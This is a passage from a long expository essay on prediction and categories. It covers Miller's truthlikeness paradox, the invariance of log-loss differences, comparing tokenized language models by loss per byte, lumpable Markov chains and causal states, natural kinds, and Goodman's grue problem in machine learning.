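Fitelson extends Miller's argument to degrees of belief. The philosopher James Joyce had proved in 1998 that if someone's degrees of belief break the rules of probability, some other degrees of belief obey the rules and are more accurate whether the claims are true or false. Fitelson imagines a person whose degree of belief is 1/2 in some claim and 1/4 in its negation, which breaks the rules because the two don't add up to 1. The Brier score counts truth as 1 and falsehood as 0 and sums the squared errors. This person's penalty is 0.313 if the claim is true and 0.813 if it is false. Someone with degrees of belief of 5/8 and 3/8 does better either way, with penalties of 0.281 and 0.781.

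Fitelson then defines two new quantities. They have the same sum as the old pair, but their difference is the old sum divided by eight times the old difference. (Applying the same rule again restores the old pair.) The first person's numbers become 9/16 and 3/16, and the second person's become 3/4 and 1/4. The true values become 9/16 and 7/16 if the claim is true, and 7/16 and 9/16 if it is false. The first person's penalty is 0.063 if the claim is true and 0.156 if it is false, compared with 0.070 and 0.195 for the second person, so the person who breaks the rules now does better in both cases.

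This result is more limited than Miller's. Fitelson shows it for only one person's degrees of belief, and notes that no simple linear translation like Miller's will produce it. He also grants that some other degrees of belief that obey the rules still score better than that person's in the new quantities. The translation is also strange, because it is undefined for someone who thinks a claim exactly as likely as its negation, and it turns degrees of belief of 51% and 49% into 3.625 and −2.625.

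The argument also assumes that a person who estimates the old quantities at 5/8 and 3/8 must estimate the new ones at 3/4 and 1/4. This is false if an estimate is an expected value. Someone who is 5/8 confident in the claim should expect the first new quantity to be 5/8 × 9/16 + 3/8 × 7/16, or about 0.52, instead of 0.75. Fitelson points out that Joyce can't give this answer, because he denied that estimates are expected values. An ordinary forecaster has no such commitment, so the reversal poses little problem for them. *Epistemic Vindication, Truthlikeness and Credence* (Mărginean, 2026) contrasts ranking propositions by closeness to truth with scoring probabilities by the Brier score, and defends a unified approach.

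### Why differences in log loss survive translation

In *Comments on David Miller* (1975), the statistician I. J. Good answered Miller that straight-line distance need not be the best measure of closeness. He added that the ratio between two probability densities stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of variables. The logarithm of that ratio is the difference between two forecasters' log losses, so that difference stays the same too.

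When a quantity varies continuously, a forecast assigns it a density, which is probability per unit. Changing the variable stretches or squeezes the units, so the density has to change too. If *f*(*x*) is the density for *x*, and *y* = *g*(*x*) is the new variable, the density for *y* is

$$\tilde f(y) = \frac{f(x)}{|g'(x)|}$$

where *g*′(*x*) is the rate at which *y* changes with *x*. The log loss becomes

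$$-\log_2 \tilde f(y) = -\log_2 f(x) + \log_2 |g'(x)|$$

The last term depends on the outcome and on the change of variable, but not on the forecast. For two forecasts *f*₁ and *f*₂ of the same outcome it is therefore identical, and it disappears on subtraction:

$$-\log_2 \tilde f_1(y) + \log_2 \tilde f_2(y) = -\log_2 f_1(x) + \log_2 f_2(x)$$

The correction factor cancels in the same way when there are several variables. It is then the absolute value of the determinant of the Jacobian, the table of rates at which each new variable changes with each old one.

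For example, suppose two people forecast the side of a square field. One spreads the probability evenly from 0 to 10 metres, a density of 0.1 per metre, and the other spreads it evenly from 2 to 6 metres, a density of 0.25. If the side turns out to be 4 metres, their log losses are 3.32 and 2 bits, a difference of 1.32. If the area is scored instead, both densities shrink by a factor of 8, because at a side of 4 metres the area grows at a rate of 8 square metres per metre of side. The losses rise to 6.32 and 5 bits, but the difference is still 1.32. The size of a log loss for a continuous quantity therefore means little by itself, since even switching from metres to centimetres adds 6.64 bits, but these changes don't affect the difference between the forecasters' losses.

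Under squared error, a change of variable can change how forecasters compare, because it alters each forecaster's error by an amount that depends on the forecast.

To apply this to H1 and H2, we have to turn their predictions into probability forecasts. Suppose each forecast gives the velocities independent normal distributions, centered on the predicted values, with a standard deviation of 0.1. H2 then has the lower log loss, by 4.6 bits. When the forecasts are translated into *a* and *b*, the errors in the two quantities have a correlation of 0.99. H2 misses *a* and *b* in the same direction, by 0.2 and 0.3, which fits that correlation. H1 misses *a* by 0.075 and gets *b* exactly right, which its forecast makes very unlikely. H2's log loss is still lower by 4.6 bits. *Resolution of the Miller-Popper paradox* (Eyre, 2023) makes a similar calculation, with the uncertainty in the observation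 rather than the forecasts, and finds that H1's penalty is 7.3 times H2's in both sets of quantities.

A critic could reply that this only replaces a choice of quantities with a choice of uncertainties. If the independent distributions surround the predictions of *a* and *b*, H1 scores better by 9.0 bits. In *Corroboration and uncertainty*, Eyre (2024) extends his solution to the weather example and concedes that different uncertainties would reverse the ranking there. But changing the uncertainties changes the forecasts, since it gives the same events different probabilities. People can partly test which uncertainties are right by checking how often errors of each size occur and whether they occur together.

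The theories that Miller had in mind made exact predictions. H1 and H2 would then both have given the truth zero probability, so both would have an infinite log loss. In that case log loss can't rank the two theories, and Miller's conclusion stands. Log loss avoids his reversals only by requiring a forecaster to give more than a single number. Eyre dismisses the exact case as irrelevant to science, where every observation and prediction is uncertain.

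The result also requires the judge to score the whole set of quantities. With the original distributions, H1 beats H2 by about half a bit if the judge scores either *a* or *b* alone, but loses by 4.6 bits if the judge scores them jointly. Scoring only one quantity ignores that the errors should be correlated. A model can therefore be better overall but worse on the one quantity someone asks about. This doesn't contradict the derivation, because keeping *b* and dropping *a* is not an invertible change.

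Bosse and colleagues note that log loss avoids the problem of choosing a scale. Epidemiologists often use other scores anyway, because log loss penalizes an occasional bad forecast very heavily and is hard to calculate when teams submit only a list of ranges.

### Tokens and bytes

The same problem arises with language models, which predict text one token at a time. A token is a piece of text such as a word or part of a word. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, and different models divide the same sentence differently. Their average losses per token are not directly comparable, because a model with longer tokens has to predict more text in each one.

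*Lossless Vocabulary Reduction for Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2025) gives an example in which all text consists of 0s and 1s. The vocabulary is 0, 1, 00 and 001, and the program that divides the text into tokens always takes the longest one that fits. The model gives probability 0.5 to the first token being 00. Suppose it gives 0.2 to the first token being 001. If the text is 001, it is one token, and the loss is −log₂ 0.2, or 2.32 bits.

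Removing 001 from the vocabulary turns the same text into 00 followed by 1. The old probabilities can't be used directly, because the original model never puts 1 after 00, where the dividing program would have used 001. The new ones come from adding up the probabilities of all the texts that begin with the required digits. Text beginning with 00 has probability 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, and the probability that a 1 comes next is 0.2/0.7, about 0.29. The two losses are 0.51 and 1.81 bits, which again sum to 2.32. The loss per token has halved to 1.16 bits although the forecast is the same. The loss per digit is 0.77 bits in both cases.

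Loss per token can make the less accurate of two models look better. Suppose one model divides a passage of 1,000 bytes into 250 tokens and averages 3.2 bits per token, while another divides it into 400 tokens and averages 2.2. (Computers store text in bytes, and an ordinary English letter takes one.) The second model has the lower loss per token, but its total loss is higher, at 880 bits against 800, or 0.88 bits per byte against 0.80. Total loss and loss per byte are the figures to compare, because both models predicted the same bytes.

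Exact conversion between vocabularies is possible in general. *Cross-Tokenizer Likelihood Scoring Algorithms for Language Model Distillation* (2025) covers vocabularies built by byte-pair encoding, a common method that makes tokens by merging pieces of text that often occur together. Its method converts a model to an equivalent one that predicts single bytes, then converts that model to the other vocabulary. The two vocabularies only need to share the same basic alphabet.

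One complication is that several strings of tokens can spell the same text. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) explains that the probability a model gives to a text depends on the tokens it might produce and on what they spell. The program that divides text into tokens matters only for training. The probability of a text is therefore the sum of the probabilities of every string of tokens that spells it, but the usual practice is to count only the string that the program would choose.

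Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues (2024), in *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters*, measured how much this leaves out. They tested four public models on Wikipedia text and approximated the full sum by keeping only the most probable divisions. The loss of Meta's Llama-3.2-1B fell from 0.76 to 0.64 bits per byte, and that of Microsoft's phi-4 from 0.68 to 0.56. The order of the four models did not change, but the correction for Llama-3.2-1B was larger than the gap of 0.10 between it and the much bigger Llama-3.1-8B under the usual method. A comparison that corrected only one model could therefore easily rank the models wrongly.

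Vieira and colleagues also show that carelessly converting text into tokens can spoil a prediction. Given the start of the proverb about the kingdom of the blind, up to "the", OpenAI's GPT-2 assigns a probability of 0.98 to " one" as the next token. If the user types a space after "the", the probability of "one" falls to 0.0000005. GPT-2's vocabulary normally attaches a space to the word that follows it, so a space by itself rarely appeared in this position in the model's training data. Conditioning on the characters instead, by adding up the probabilities of every string of tokens that could begin with the typed text, fixes the problem. The model could already predict the proverb, and the error came from incorrectly converting the user's text into tokens, which are the model's categories.

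In the experiments in *The Price of Token Boundaries* (2026), every vocabulary includes all the single bytes, so that each model can represent any text, and the end-of-text marker counts as zero bytes long. Models with different vocabularies can still differ in loss per byte, because training may have taught them different things. Loss per byte is also a limited guide to which parts of a text are hard to predict. *Byte Language Models* (2026) compares models that predict bytes with models that predict larger tokens, and finds that the byte models have more bytes with almost no loss and more with a very high loss. Most of that contrast comes from the token boundaries, since a token's loss has to be spread over its bytes, whereas a byte model can have a high loss on the first letter of a word and a low loss on the rest.

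## When does grouping things into kinds cost accuracy?

A kind is a group of cases that a system treats alike. Grouping therefore discards differences between cases, so Huang's proof that recoding preserves accuracy does not cover it. Grouping can never improve the best possible forecast, because a forecaster who can tell two cases apart can also ignore the difference. It doesn't always make the forecast worse, and for simple processes mathematicians know exactly when it does.

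### Merging states without loss

A Markov chain is a process that moves from state to state, where the probability of each next state depends only on the present one. Here is a chain with three states:

| Present state | Next is A | Next is B | Next is C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

In the long run the chain spends 25% of its time in A, 50% in B and 25% in C.

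Suppose a system merges A and B into one kind and has to predict whether C comes next. If C follows each of them with probability 0.2, the system will predict C with probability 0.2 whether or not it distinguishes A from B, so merging them does not make this prediction less accurate.

Now suppose the system merges B and C and has to predict A. A follows B 10% of the time and follows C 30% of the time. When the chain is in one of these two states, it is in B two thirds of the time. A forecaster who can tell B from C has an average log loss of 0.469 bits in B and 0.881 bits in C, which comes to

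$$\tfrac{2}{3}(0.469) + \tfrac{1}{3}(0.881) = 0.606 \text{ bits}$$

A forecaster who knows only "B or C" has to give the same probability in both cases. The best choice is the average, 0.167, which gives a loss of 0.650 bits. Merging B and C adds 0.044 bits of loss per forecast.

In a 1960 textbook, John Kemeny and J. Laurie Snell called a Markov chain "lumpable" for a given grouping of its states into kinds if the sequence of kinds is itself a Markov chain, however the original chain starts. *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* (Atay, Banisch and colleagues, 2016) restates their theorem that a chain is lumpable exactly when all states of the same kind have the same total probability of moving into any given kind. A forecaster who knows only the current kind can then predict the next kind as well as one who knows the exact state.

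Kemeny and Snell's example is the weather in the Land of Oz. Sun follows a quarter of rainy days and a quarter of snowy days, so a forecaster can merge rain and snow into "bad weather" and predict sunshine just as well. Merging sun and rain into "no snow" makes snow harder to predict, because snow follows half of sunny days but only a quarter of rainy ones.

Grouping can greatly reduce the number of states in a model without losing accuracy. Atay and colleagues describe a model of 100 people who each hold one of two opinions. At each step, one person looks at another and usually copies that person's opinion. The people belong to two communities of 50 and mostly look at members of their own. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible arrangements of opinions. Recording only how many people in each community hold the first opinion reduces these to 51 × 51 = 2,601 kinds. This loses nothing that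 would help to predict the two counts, because people in the same community are interchangeable. Recording only the sum of the two counts does lose useful information. A total of 50 could mean that the communities are unanimous on opposite sides, in which case the total will change slowly, or that both are evenly split, in which case it will change often.

Exact lumpability is rare. *Lumpings of Markov chains, entropy rate preservation, and higher-order lumpability* (2012) cites a proof by Leonid Gurvits and James Ledoux that lumpable chains are "nowhere dense", so an arbitrarily small change in the probabilities can destroy the property. But merging states in a chain that is almost lumpable reduces accuracy very little. If C followed B 21% of the time instead of 20%, merging A and B would reduce accuracy by about 0.0001 bits per forecast.

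Remembering earlier kinds can recover some of what a merge loses. Atay and colleagues derive an identity for this. Let *X* be the present state, *Y* its kind, *Y*′ the next kind and *H* the history of earlier kinds. The expression *I*(*P*; *Q* | *R*) means the number of bits by which learning *Q* improves the average forecast of *P* for someone who already knows *R*. Then

$$I(Y'; X \mid Y) = I(Y'; H \mid Y) + I(Y'; X \mid Y, H)$$

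The left side is the accuracy lost by merging. The first term on the right is the part of that loss that can be recovered using the history, and the second is the part that remains.

In the three-state chain, knowing the history hardly helps. If the chain has just left A for "B or C", it is in B with probability 0.6, and the forecast for A should be 0.18. After a long stay in "B or C", the forecast should fall to 0.163. Both are so close to 0.167 that using the entire history recovers only about 0.0002 of the 0.044 bits. However, the system in the earlier example that kept *x* and discarded *y* could recover all the accuracy it lost by storing one past value of *x*.

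The best grouping also depends on what the system has to predict. Merging A and B doesn't reduce accuracy when predicting whether C comes next. When predicting whether A comes next, the same merge adds 0.138 bits of error per forecast, more than three times as much as merging B and C.

### Causal states

Kemeny and Snell's condition applies to states that are already defined. Often a forecaster has only a record of past observations and must decide which pasts to treat alike. In computational mechanics, a theory that the physicist James Crutchfield and others have developed since the 1980s, two pasts belong to the same kind exactly when they give the same probabilities for every possible future. These kinds are called the causal states of the process.

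For example, suppose a machine prints 0s and 1s, and the 1s always come in pairs. Unless it is halfway through a pair, it prints a 0 or starts a new pair with equal probability. There are infinitely many possible pasts but only two causal states, since the machine either is or isn't halfway through a pair. It is halfway through a pair a third of the time, and the next symbol is then certain to be 1, so a forecaster who tracks the causal state has an average loss of 0.67 bits per symbol. One who looks only at the last symbol averages 0.87, and one who ignores the past averages 0.92.

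Looking at the last ten or hundred symbols would work better but still sometimes fail, because all of them might be 1s. The forecaster needs to know whether the number of 1s since the last 0 is even or odd. No single symbol shows this, and it is easy to overlook in a string of digits.

In *Computational Mechanics*, Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that causal states predict the future as accurately as the whole past does. This follows almost directly from the definition, since the pasts in a causal state all give the same forecast. They also prove that any other grouping that predicts equally well can only subdivide the causal states (ignoring pasts that have zero probability). If a kind contained pasts from two causal states, it would have to average two different forecasts, which would make its predictions less accurate, just as merging B and C does. Causal states therefore need the least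 memory of any grouping that loses no accuracy.

These theorems make the accuracy view precise. The process determines which distinctions a forecaster has to make, and a system that misses one will predict less accurately. The theorems are also compatible with the expression view, because systems that make all the necessary distinctions can name them differently and add any number of others without changing their forecasts.

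Shalizi and Crutchfield say their states are "causal" only in an extremely weak sense, in which one sort of event regularly follows another. The states don't show what would happen if someone interfered with the process. They also depend on whether the task is to predict the future or to work out the past from later observations. Jurgens and Crutchfield (2025) point out in *Taxonomy of Prediction* that these two tasks generally require different models, even for fairly simple processes.

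The rule also requires merged situations to have the same forecast for the whole future. A system that only has to predict the next step can sometimes merge more situations. For example, some networks trained on the board game Othello seem to merge boards that have the same legal moves.

### Natural kinds and purposes

From the 1980s on, the philosopher Richard Boyd argued that a natural kind is a cluster of properties that tend to occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. No single property is essential. Robins resemble each other in anatomy, song and diet because they share ancestors, interbreed and live in similar surroundings, even though a particular robin may lack any one of the typical traits. Someone who recognizes a robin by its breast can therefore predict what its eggs will look like. (Nelson Goodman's invented colour "grue", which fits every emerald anyone has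 examined so far, is the usual example of a category that doesn't support such predictions.)

Boyd's account gives much more reason to expect natural kinds to help under distribution shift than in the training conditions, where any stable correlation is useful. If nearly all the cows in a set of photographs stand on grass, grass is good evidence of a cow, and a system could predict well within that set by using a kind that includes both. On a beach, this correlation disappears, but hooves and udders still occur together because inheritance maintains that correlation.

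Carl Craver objected in 2009 that nature doesn't fully determine where one mechanism ends and another begins. Scientists have to decide how similar two mechanisms must be to count as the same, and their decision depends partly on what they want to explain. Boyd himself accepted that kinds are natural relative to the aims of a discipline.

John Dupré went further in *The Disorder of Things* (1993), arguing that the same things can be sorted in many equally legitimate ways, each based on real similarities, and that none is best for every purpose. Botanists long placed garlic in the lily family, for instance, but that grouping doesn't help a cook. Dubova and Goldstone (2023) note in *Carving joints into nature* that chemists have proposed hundreds of alternatives to Mendeleev's periodic table, including one for the earth sciences that groups elements by their geological features.

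The three-state chain supports Dupré to some extent, since the best merge depends on the question. But it also shows a limit to his pluralism. Someone who keeps A, B and C separate can answer every question as well as anyone who merges them, so purposes conflict only when a system has to discard information.

Danks (2015) argues in *Goal-dependence in (scientific) ontology* that two theories of the same domain can each be best for a reasonable scientific goal even though their ontologies are incompatible. His two case studies are about artificial causal systems and how to divide the ocean into regions. In the artificial systems, the variables that best predict an outcome from observations can differ from those that best predict it after an intervention.

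In a hypothetical example that Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines published in 2004, one type of cholesterol raises the risk of heart disease, another lowers it, and people's levels of the two nearly always rise and fall together. Total cholesterol might then predict heart disease almost as well as the two separate measurements. But if doctors introduce a drug that raises only the protective type, total cholesterol goes up while the risk goes down. Combining the two types barely reduces accuracy in the observed population, but it leads to the wrong forecast for patients who take the drug.

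Danks bases his pluralism on the fact that nobody can observe the world's objects directly, not on cognitive limits. Scientists therefore have to judge an ontology, he argues, by how well its theories serve their goals. But when competing ontologies group the same measurements into broader categories, a forecaster who could keep all the measurements wouldn't have to choose between them.

People may also fail to notice that their kinds make their predictions less accurate. Dubova and Goldstone argue that scientific categories influence the evidence that scientists later use to judge them. Researchers seldom look for differences within a category, and they measure the properties that distinguish their categories more accurately than other properties. If the records of the three-state chain never distinguish B from C, the only sign of the missing distinction is the 0.0002 bits that using the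 history recovers, and a statistician would need tens of thousands of observations to detect it.

### Categories as instruments of prediction

In *The Adaptive Nature of Human Categorization* (1991), the psychologist John R. Anderson argued that the purpose of sorting objects into kinds is to predict features people have not yet observed. In his model, a category's name is another feature to predict.

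Anderson's learner sees objects one at a time. For each new object, it calculates how likely the object is to belong to each existing kind or to a new one. Before it considers the object's features, the probability of an existing kind is

$$P(k) = \frac{c\,n_k}{(1-c) + c\,n}$$

where *n* is the number of objects so far, *n*<sub>k</sub> is the number in kind *k*, and *c* is the probability that two randomly chosen objects belong to the same kind. Large kinds are therefore more likely to gain new members. The learner then adjusts these probabilities according to how common the object's features are in each kind. To predict an unseen feature, it averages over all the kinds:

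$$P(\text{feature} \mid \text{object}) = \sum_k P(k \mid \text{object})\,P(\text{feature} \mid k)$$

Suppose the learner has seen four animals with feathers that fly and two with fur that don't, and has grouped them into two kinds, using *c* = 0.5. It then sees a seventh animal and knows only that it has feathers. To avoid extreme estimates from small samples, the learner acts as if each kind also contained one extra animal with each feature and one without it. The probability that the new animal belongs with the flyers is then 0.77, and the probabilities that it belongs to the other kind or to a new kind are about 0.12 each. The learner therefore predicts a 73% chance that the animal flies, compared with 62.5% if it had lumped all six animals together.

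Kinds in Anderson's model are latent variables, like Hempel's white phosphorus, and the learner didn't need them here. It could have counted how many of the feathered animals flew and applied the same adjustment, which gives 83%. Kinds become useful when a new animal has a combination of features that the learner has never seen together, because then it has no examples to count.

People don't fully follow Anderson's rule. Gregory Murphy and Brian Ross found in 1994 that when people are unsure which category something belongs to, they usually predict its features from the most likely category alone. In the example, they would predict 83% instead of 73%. If Anderson's probabilities are right, this shortcut makes predictions worse by 0.05 bits on average, slightly more than merging B and C did. The categories are right in this case, and the loss comes from ignoring uncertainty about which one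 applies.

Anderson's original method also assigns each object permanently to its most likely kind, so the order in which objects arrive can change which kinds it forms. Two learners using this method could see the same animals in different orders and end up with different categories and different predictions.

### Experiments with fine and coarse labels

Engineers can change a machine's kinds by changing its training labels. This differs from merging states because the input stays complete. A network that learns to tell dogs from cats still receives every pixel, so it could keep the breeds apart internally, but its training doesn't reward it for doing so. Similarly, a forecaster of the chain who only has to predict C loses no accuracy by treating A and B alike, and becomes less accurate only when asked about A.

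Guan Zhe Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding the Effect of Pretraining Label Granularity*, trained image classifiers on a collection with nearly 22,000 labels arranged in a hierarchy. Some classifiers learned the finest labels, and others learned broader ones. The researchers then trained all the classifiers further on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs with 1,000 classes. Those that had started with the finest labels were the most accurate on ImageNet.

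Their explanation is that a network can learn broad labels from common, easy features, while fine labels make it learn rarer ones, which help when a picture lacks the easy features. In further experiments on photographs of plants and animals, Hong and colleagues found that splitting classes helped only when the hierarchy was meaningful and fit the later task. The gain appeared on ordinary test images, so the experiment doesn't show whether fine labels help under distribution shift.

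*Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) compares networks trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes with networks trained on the 565 classes of Ecoset, which has about the same number of images. Each network had to pick the odd one out of three pictures, two from one class and one from another. ResNet-50 matched people's choices 92% of the time after training on ImageNet and 64% after training on Ecoset. But the older AlexNet did better with Ecoset, matching 55% of the time compared with 50% for ImageNet. This is weak evidence about fine labels, because all the test pictures came from ImageNet and the two collections differ in more than their number of classes.

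### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck model describes its input in categories chosen by people before it gives an answer. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Pang Wei Koh and colleagues tested this design on photographs of 200 bird species. The models first estimated 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, and then named the species from these estimates alone. They misidentified between 20% and 24% of the birds, depending on the training method, while a standard network misidentified 17.5%. In grading arthritis from knee x-rays, the bottleneck models used ten clinical concepts and were about as accurate as the standard network or slightly more accurate.

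Koh and colleagues also pasted the birds onto new backgrounds, giving each species one type of background in training and a different type in the test. The standard network's error rose to about 63%, while the best bottleneck model's error was about 48%. Using the attributes reduced the background's influence on the answer, much as Boyd's account would suggest. So on the birds, human categories reduced accuracy when test conditions matched training, but increased it when the backgrounds changed.

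People had labelled the attributes in the bottleneck models' training photographs, and some of the models' benefit in this comparison may come from that extra information. The models also pass on a number for each attribute instead of a yes or no. Later researchers found that these numbers can carry information about the answer that has nothing to do with the attribute, so this sort of bottleneck discards less than you would expect from its list of concepts. For example, the difference between 0.7 and 0.9 for "red wing" may partly encode the species.

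### Human categories in language and vision models

Networks often develop categories similar to people's without being instructed to. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) compared more than 40 language models with psychological experiments from the 1970s, in which people judged how well 1,049 items fitted 34 categories, such as whether a chair is a good example of furniture. They used a standard algorithm to sort the vectors that each model uses to represent the items into as many clusters as there were human categories. At each model's best layer, the clusters' agreement with the human categories averaged about 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

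The models matched people's judgments less closely on which members of a category are typical. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, but the models' vectors correlated only weakly with such judgments, below 0.2 for most models. BERT, a small model from 2018, reached 0.38.

Shani and colleagues also measured how well each set of categories balances compression against meaning. Their score adds two penalties, and lower is better:

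$$\mathcal{L} = I(X; C) + \beta \cdot (\text{average squared distance from an item to the centre of its category})$$

The term *I*(*X*; *C*) is the number of bits of information that an item's category provides about which item it is. For eight items in two equal categories, it is one bit. Merging categories lowers this term but usually raises the distance term, because each category then contains more varied items. The models' clusters scored better than the human categories at every number of clusters tested. Shani and colleagues conclude that language models compress aggressively, while people keep "inefficient" categories that support flexible reasoning.

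The measurements don't fully support this conclusion. The distances are between the models' own vectors, and the clustering algorithm works by making these distances small, so the models' clusters had a large built-in advantage. The score also had no clear relation to accuracy. Across models, its correlation with results on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, was only −0.20. The researchers also didn't change any model's categories and test it again, so their study can't show whether more humanlike categories would raise or lower accuracy.

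Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues made this change in vision models and published the main results in *Nature* as *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (2025). They started from the observation that vision models group similar dog breeds well but often miss broader kinds. One model placed lizards close to plants and fruit because the photographs had similar textures, colours and backgrounds.

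The researchers began with a large collection of human judgments about which of three objects is the odd one out. They adjusted a strong vision model, the "teacher", until its choices matched people's 61.7% of the time, up from 44.2%. (People are inconsistent, so the most any model could reach is about 67%.) They then used the teacher to pick the odd one out in ten million sets of three ImageNet pictures, and trained other vision models to reproduce its choices. After this training, the models represented lizards as similar to other animals.

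Muttenthaler and colleagues froze each model and trained a simple classifier on its output. When the classifier had just one labelled example of each class, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. All the models also improved under distribution shift, where the classifier trained on some members of a category and was tested on others, such as learning "dog" from Dalmatians and schnauzers and then classifying poodles. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that vision models tend to get wrong, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

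The average gains in the 2024 version's supplement are smaller. Accuracy rose by 1.5 points on a corrected version of the ordinary ImageNet test, where conditions are familiar, and by 5.6 points on ImageNet-A, where they have shifted. Some strong models gained nothing or became slightly worse when the shift was to blurred and noisy pictures or to drawings and sculptures.

It is less certain that the human categories caused the improvement. When Muttenthaler and colleagues repeated the procedure with a teacher they had not adjusted to human judgments, most of the improvement in learning from few examples remained, so the models had mainly benefited from copying a stronger model. Models that copied the adjusted teacher still did better in 80 of 110 comparisons, a small but statistically significant advantage. When the researchers skipped the teacher and trained two models directly on the human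 judgments, accuracy on ImageNet with one example per class nearly always fell.

In another step, the researchers chose which pictures to compare, and the source of the kinds made little difference. They normally took two pictures from one cluster and a third from a different cluster, using clusters derived from the teacher's representations. Using ImageNet's human-made classes instead gave virtually the same accuracy with one example per class. Choosing pictures at random was consistently worse, so the comparisons did need to be based on some sensible grouping.

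## Why do some categories allow learning from fewer examples?

A single labelled photograph of a dog is not enough to determine which features a classifier should use to recognise other dogs. More examples rule out some possibilities, but the philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) that there are always hypotheses left that fit all the evidence but lead to different predictions about the next case. He illustrated this with the colour "grue".

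Suppose a gemologist has examined many emeralds and found all of them green. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* defines a thing as grue if it is green and examined before some future time *t*, or blue and not examined before *t*. Every emerald the gemologist has examined is therefore grue as well as green. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit these observations equally well, but the first implies that an emerald first examined after *t* will be green, while the second implies that it will be blue.

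Whether a word's definition mentions a time depends on which words a language starts with. In 1947, Carnap suggested the kind of restriction that would exclude "grue" because we define it using a time, as we don't need to do for "green". Goodman answered with a second word, "bleen", for things that are blue if someone examines them before *t* and green otherwise. Someone who grew up speaking of grue and bleen would have to define a green thing as one that is grue if someone examines it before *t* and bleen otherwise, so their definition of "green" would mention a time. The definitions in the two languages have exactly the same form, so nothing in their grammar or meanings shows which words to use for prediction.

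Either speaker can state either hypothesis, since "all emeralds are grue" means "emeralds examined before *t* are green and the rest are blue". In this respect they seem to resemble the atomist and the mereologist. For anyone who knows the date, replacing green and blue with grue and bleen is an invertible recoding, and Huang's proof applies to it. But the speakers will make different forecasts if each favours the hypothesis that is shorter in their own language.

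For a Bayesian learner, the difference comes from the probabilities it gives the hypotheses before seeing any data. The learner multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the probability of each observation under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the English speaker starts with 0.99 for "all green" and 0.01 for "all grue", and the grue speaker starts with the reverse. Both then see 1,000 green emeralds before *t*. Each of these observations has a probability of 1 under both hypotheses, so the learners' probabilities don't change. If the first emerald after *t* is green, the English speaker's log loss is 0.01 bits and the grue speaker's is 6.64 bits. Both are then certain that all emeralds are green, so their predictions no longer differ.

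If the grue speaker had started with the English speaker's probabilities, the two would have made the same forecasts throughout. The loss therefore comes from the learner's inductive bias, and the vocabulary matters only if it influences that bias.

### Which words to trust

Goodman's own solution was to look at which words people have used to make predictions. "Green" is better entrenched than "grue" because people have made far more predictions with it or with words that apply to the same things. When two conflicting hypotheses fit past observations equally well, he chose the one with the better entrenched word. A new word can inherit entrenchment from an older one, so scientists aren't confined to their existing vocabulary.

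This describes how people choose. Goodman didn't aim to do more, since he thought Hume had shown that nobody can justify induction in a stronger sense. But it gives the designer of a learning system no reason to expect entrenched words to predict better. If *t* is still in the future, every correct prediction that people have made with "green" would also have been correct with "grue".

Quine's explanation, in "Natural Kinds" (1969), was that people are born with a sense of similarity, without which they could learn nothing from examples, and that green emeralds seem more alike by this sense than grue ones. Natural selection could have shaped this sense, because animals that generalize badly tend to die before they reproduce. Quine admitted that this argument relies on biology, and therefore on induction. The argument also doesn't help much with grue, because selection has acted only in the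 past, when animals that expected grue would have done just as well as animals that expected green. It better explains why animals avoid ordinary mistakes, such as sorting berries by size when colour indicates poison. Quine also thought that science improves on the innate sense, as when biologists decided that a marsupial mouse is more like a kangaroo than an ordinary mouse.

"All emeralds are green" is simpler than "all emeralds are grue" in English, but the grue sentence is just as short in a language that has "grue" as a basic word. Speaks (2006), in *Goodman's new riddle of induction*, sorts attempts to disqualify "grue" on grounds other than simplicity into appeals to definability and appeals to unnatural properties. Engineers who want a learner to prefer simple explanations also have difficulty defining simplicity. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *TabPFN*, gave their network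 such a preference, and they acknowledge that any notion of simplicity depends on choosing a criterion. They measured simplicity by the number of nodes and parameters in the process that generates the data.

A machine can also register green with a camera alone, but it needs a clock as well to register grue. Engineers rarely meet grue in its original form because their sensors supply green, and a fixed network that never receives the date can't predict a switch to blue. This doesn't refute Goodman, because a grue speaker would say that the camera changes its response at *t*.

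The riddle takes other forms in machine learning, according to *Machines Learn Better with Better Data Ontology* (Li, 2023), which applies it to learning from labelled examples. Different models often fit the same data about equally well, which the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect. These models may disagree in new conditions, a problem known as underspecification. For example, a network that relies on hooves and one that relies on grass would disagree about the cow on the beach. Li recommends choosing categories consistent with what scientists already know about a phenomenon, and gives examples from climate science.

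A defender of the expression view can accept this advice and attribute the improvement to the knowledge. If a climatologist sorts storms by how they form, the labels may contain information that was not in the learner's measurements. In *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, Termine, Ratti and Facchini (2024) report that philosophers disagree about how much knowledge of this kind machine learning uses. Some think scientists use theory to choose which quantities to record but assume nothing about how those quantities depend on each other. Others think experts contribute knowledge at every stage. Termine and colleagues consider both views too simple. They say that the choice and construction of features is crucial to predictive performance, and that large deep learning systems now mostly construct their own features.

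### Averages over all possible worlds

Li also connects the riddle to David Wolpert's 1996 no-free-lunch theorem. According to the theorem, if every possible task is equally likely, all learners make the same average number of errors on cases they haven't seen.

Suppose there are eight possible cases, each with the answer yes or no, and a learner has seen the answers to five. The remaining three answers can come in 2³ = 8 combinations. Whatever the learner guesses, it gets all three right in one combination, two right in three, one right in three and none right in one. Across the eight combinations, it averages 1.5 right answers, the same as tossing a coin. A learner that found a perfect pattern in the first five answers and then predicted the opposite would also average 1.5.

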